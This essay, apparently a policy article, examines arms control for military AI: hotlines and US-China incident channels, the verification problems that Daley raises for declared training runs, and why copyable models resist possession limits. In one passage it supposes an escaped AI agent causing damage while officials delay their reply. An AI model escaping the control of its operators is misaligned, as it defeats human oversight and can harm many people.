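Where rivals cannot check on each other, arms control officials have often turned to confidence-building measures. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Americans used it in 1967 to explain fleet movements in the Mediterranean that Moscow might have taken as hostile, according to The Watch, a defence magazine. A 1988 agreement required each side to give at least 24 hours' notice of a long-range ballistic missile launch, including the launch and impact areas. Each could trust these notices without inspectors because its own satellites could detect an unannounced launch.

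Scholars suggested similar confidence-building measures for military AI well before the recent summits, for example in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Miotto's *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* proposes adapting a European agreement on military transparency. Such measures are attractive partly because treaties are politically difficult. Lawfare observes that confidence-building has returned as governments struggle to create treaties or even keep existing ones.

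Erica Lonergan places the US-China incident channel agreed in September 2026 in this tradition. She thinks it is meant to make the rivals less opaque to each other and lower the risk of accidental escalation. In her view, both governments want the military advantages of AI but fear what it could do to decisions about nuclear weapons. A voluntary channel addresses the fear without requiring either to give up the advantages. She adds that Beijing also sees AI as a risk to the Communist Party's rule. The two governments may therefore disagree about which incidents are serious enough to report.

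The main objection is that China has rarely used earlier channels with the United States in crises. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) lists a presidential phone link between Washington and Beijing in 1998, a defence link in 2008 and a 2014 understanding on notifying each other of major military activities. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Jiang Zemin refused Bill Clinton's call for several days. In 2023 Beijing declined a call on the defence link after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon.

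Freeman and McFarland explain that Chinese leaders think crisis links encourage risky American behaviour, as a seatbelt might encourage someone to speed. Lower-ranking Chinese officials also cannot answer until the leadership has decided on a position, which may take days, and an escaped AI agent could do a lot of damage in that time. A better phone line won't change Beijing's view of American conduct, but a text-based link might help with the delay, because a junior official could acknowledge a message without having to reply to it. Freeman and McFarland take this proposal from the risk expert Christian Ruhl.

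The link worked at least once, in 2020, when General Mark Milley used it to reassure his Chinese counterpart that Donald Trump was not going to start a crisis before the election. Freeman and McFarland note that Beijing welcomed the message because it thought American military action might be close. Unofficial contacts had helped by passing Chinese worries to the Pentagon.

Other analysts disagree about how much to ask of the AI dialogue. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings with a narrow scope, based partly on a 1998 agreement for the two armed forces to discuss safety at sea. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalls that past AI talks turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or broke down over unrelated issues. The free-market R Street Institute, in *AI Dialogue with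 China*, supports voluntary norms but fears that Treasury officials, wanting something that looks good at a summit, will agree to binding commitments and to verifiable metrics, which arms control officials would normally consider an achievement.

So far, voluntary measures on AI have been easy to start and easy to drop. The American political declaration attracted more than 50 governments, then stopped functioning when the administration changed, and endorsements of the REAIM texts fell in 2026. A treaty might have been more awkward to abandon, though the United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. The change in American policy explains most of the declaration's decline, but its designers could have made it less dependent on one government by giving it a secretariat or a second host.

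### Daley's three warnings about verification

Governments have often made arms control agreements without verification, though American officials often treat it as a condition for a binding agreement. Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control treaties signed between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. Others relied on states to report on themselves or only let them raise concerns. Governments made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The researchers compiled these figures at a two-day workshop, and their count gives minor agreements the same weight as major ones.

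The amount of verification that governments demand is also partly a political choice. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but neither government derived its number from seismic data. Each had decided how much uncertainty it would tolerate. They could not agree on a number or settle their other differences, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

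Daley applies this history to a possible agreement under which the United States and China would declare any AI training run above a certain amount of computing power. Inspectors could look for the data centres, their power supply and their chips. Neither side would have to stop developing AI. He cautions that the idea works only if both countries want warning of what the other is doing. A country that expected a lasting victory from being first would have little reason to join.

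He first warns that evidence of compliance comes mixed with secrets. An inspector who checks whether a training run stayed below the limit might also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computers or how a company organises its most valuable work. Daley therefore wants "filterability", meaning the inspected party can control and audit what the monitoring system collects and reveals. He concedes that nobody has shown this can work against a hostile state.

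The second warning is that better monitoring can make agreement harder because it can also mean better spying. An AI system that checks a rival's records for forbidden training runs could combine those records with satellite images and job advertisements to estimate when the rival's next model will be ready. The inspected country must also consider what future software might find in the stored data. It may share less with inspectors as a result, which leaves the other side less certain and more inclined to ask for greater access.

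Daley's third warning concerns what counts as "adequate" verification. In the test-ban debate, opponents pointed out that a country might muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity. This was possible but difficult, and scientists could not decide for politicians whether the remaining risk was acceptable. An opponent of an AI agreement could likewise cite every imaginable way of hiding a training run as proof that verification is impossible. Daley suggests that experts from both sides test such claims, with agreed assumptions and known funding, before governments have fixed their positions.

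He does not let negotiators blame every failure on technology or on bad faith. But his example is a bilateral deal on large training runs, which is very different from a CCW protocol. The deal also relies on measuring computing power, which he admits will not remain a reliable guide to a model's abilities. Developers are learning to train models more efficiently, and a model can gain new abilities by reasoning for longer without a new training run.

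### Software that companies hold and copy

Many arms control methods assume that governments possess the thing they want to limit and that it is hard to reproduce, but neither is usually true of a frontier model.

| Method | Missiles or mines | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying stockpiles | Observers can watch parties destroy the weapons | An owner can delete one copy and keep another |
| Counting | Inspectors can count launchers | One model can serve thousands of civilian and military users |
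| Advance notice | Satellites can detect an unannounced launch | Large training runs need visible data centres; a software update may leave no outside sign |
| Rules on use | Investigators can examine the site of an attack | They also need the logs and the exact version of the software |

Arms control rules on human conduct transfer best to AI, because a duty to check a target or investigate a mistake still makes sense after a system is updated, provided that the army keeps proper records. Limits on possession are the least transferable. Daley notes that a monitoring system provides "information, not a warning" if it detects a forbidden training run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

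Shaw and colleagues conclude that governments and companies should act earlier, through "anticipatory arms control", meaning restraint before a technology takes military forms or becomes difficult to restrict. They think AI fits poorly with treaties on things that states can define, limit and monitor, because it may have its main effects by changing other systems. For example, a model used in nuclear command might alter how leaders interpret a warning without changing the number of warheads. The CCW's early ban on blinding lasers is an encouraging precedent, but a government could renounce those lasers without giving up a technology that its whole economy needed.

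In April 2026 Shaw and colleagues' research centre brought together more than 100 people from governments, universities, national laboratories and AI companies at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. The organisers later issued seven principles for AI in nuclear and biological security, including meaningful human control over nuclear weapons use and a duty for developers to help anticipate risks. Shaw and colleagues want this process to support existing treaties rather than replace them, and to move faster than formal review conferences can. Several leading AI companies and some governments have endorsed it.

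Bringing companies in corrects a weakness of the CCW and the First Committee. But the principles are about as general as the first REAIM document, and the organisers acknowledge that many firms and investors do not yet see nuclear and biological restraint as their responsibility. Competition can also lead a company to drop its promises. Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* reports that Anthropic removed a commitment to pause development if it could not demonstrate adequate safety measures. The company argued that such promises do not work when competitors do not make them too.

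Arms control officials know this problem well, since governments have long refused to disarm alone. They have experience designing commitments that rivals take on at the same time, and companies cannot easily design such commitments for themselves. They have much less experience writing commitments that a company must carry out and a government can enforce. The Asilomar organisers plan a second conference in April 2027, with UNIDIR as a partner, where disarmament researchers and AI developers could work on these together.
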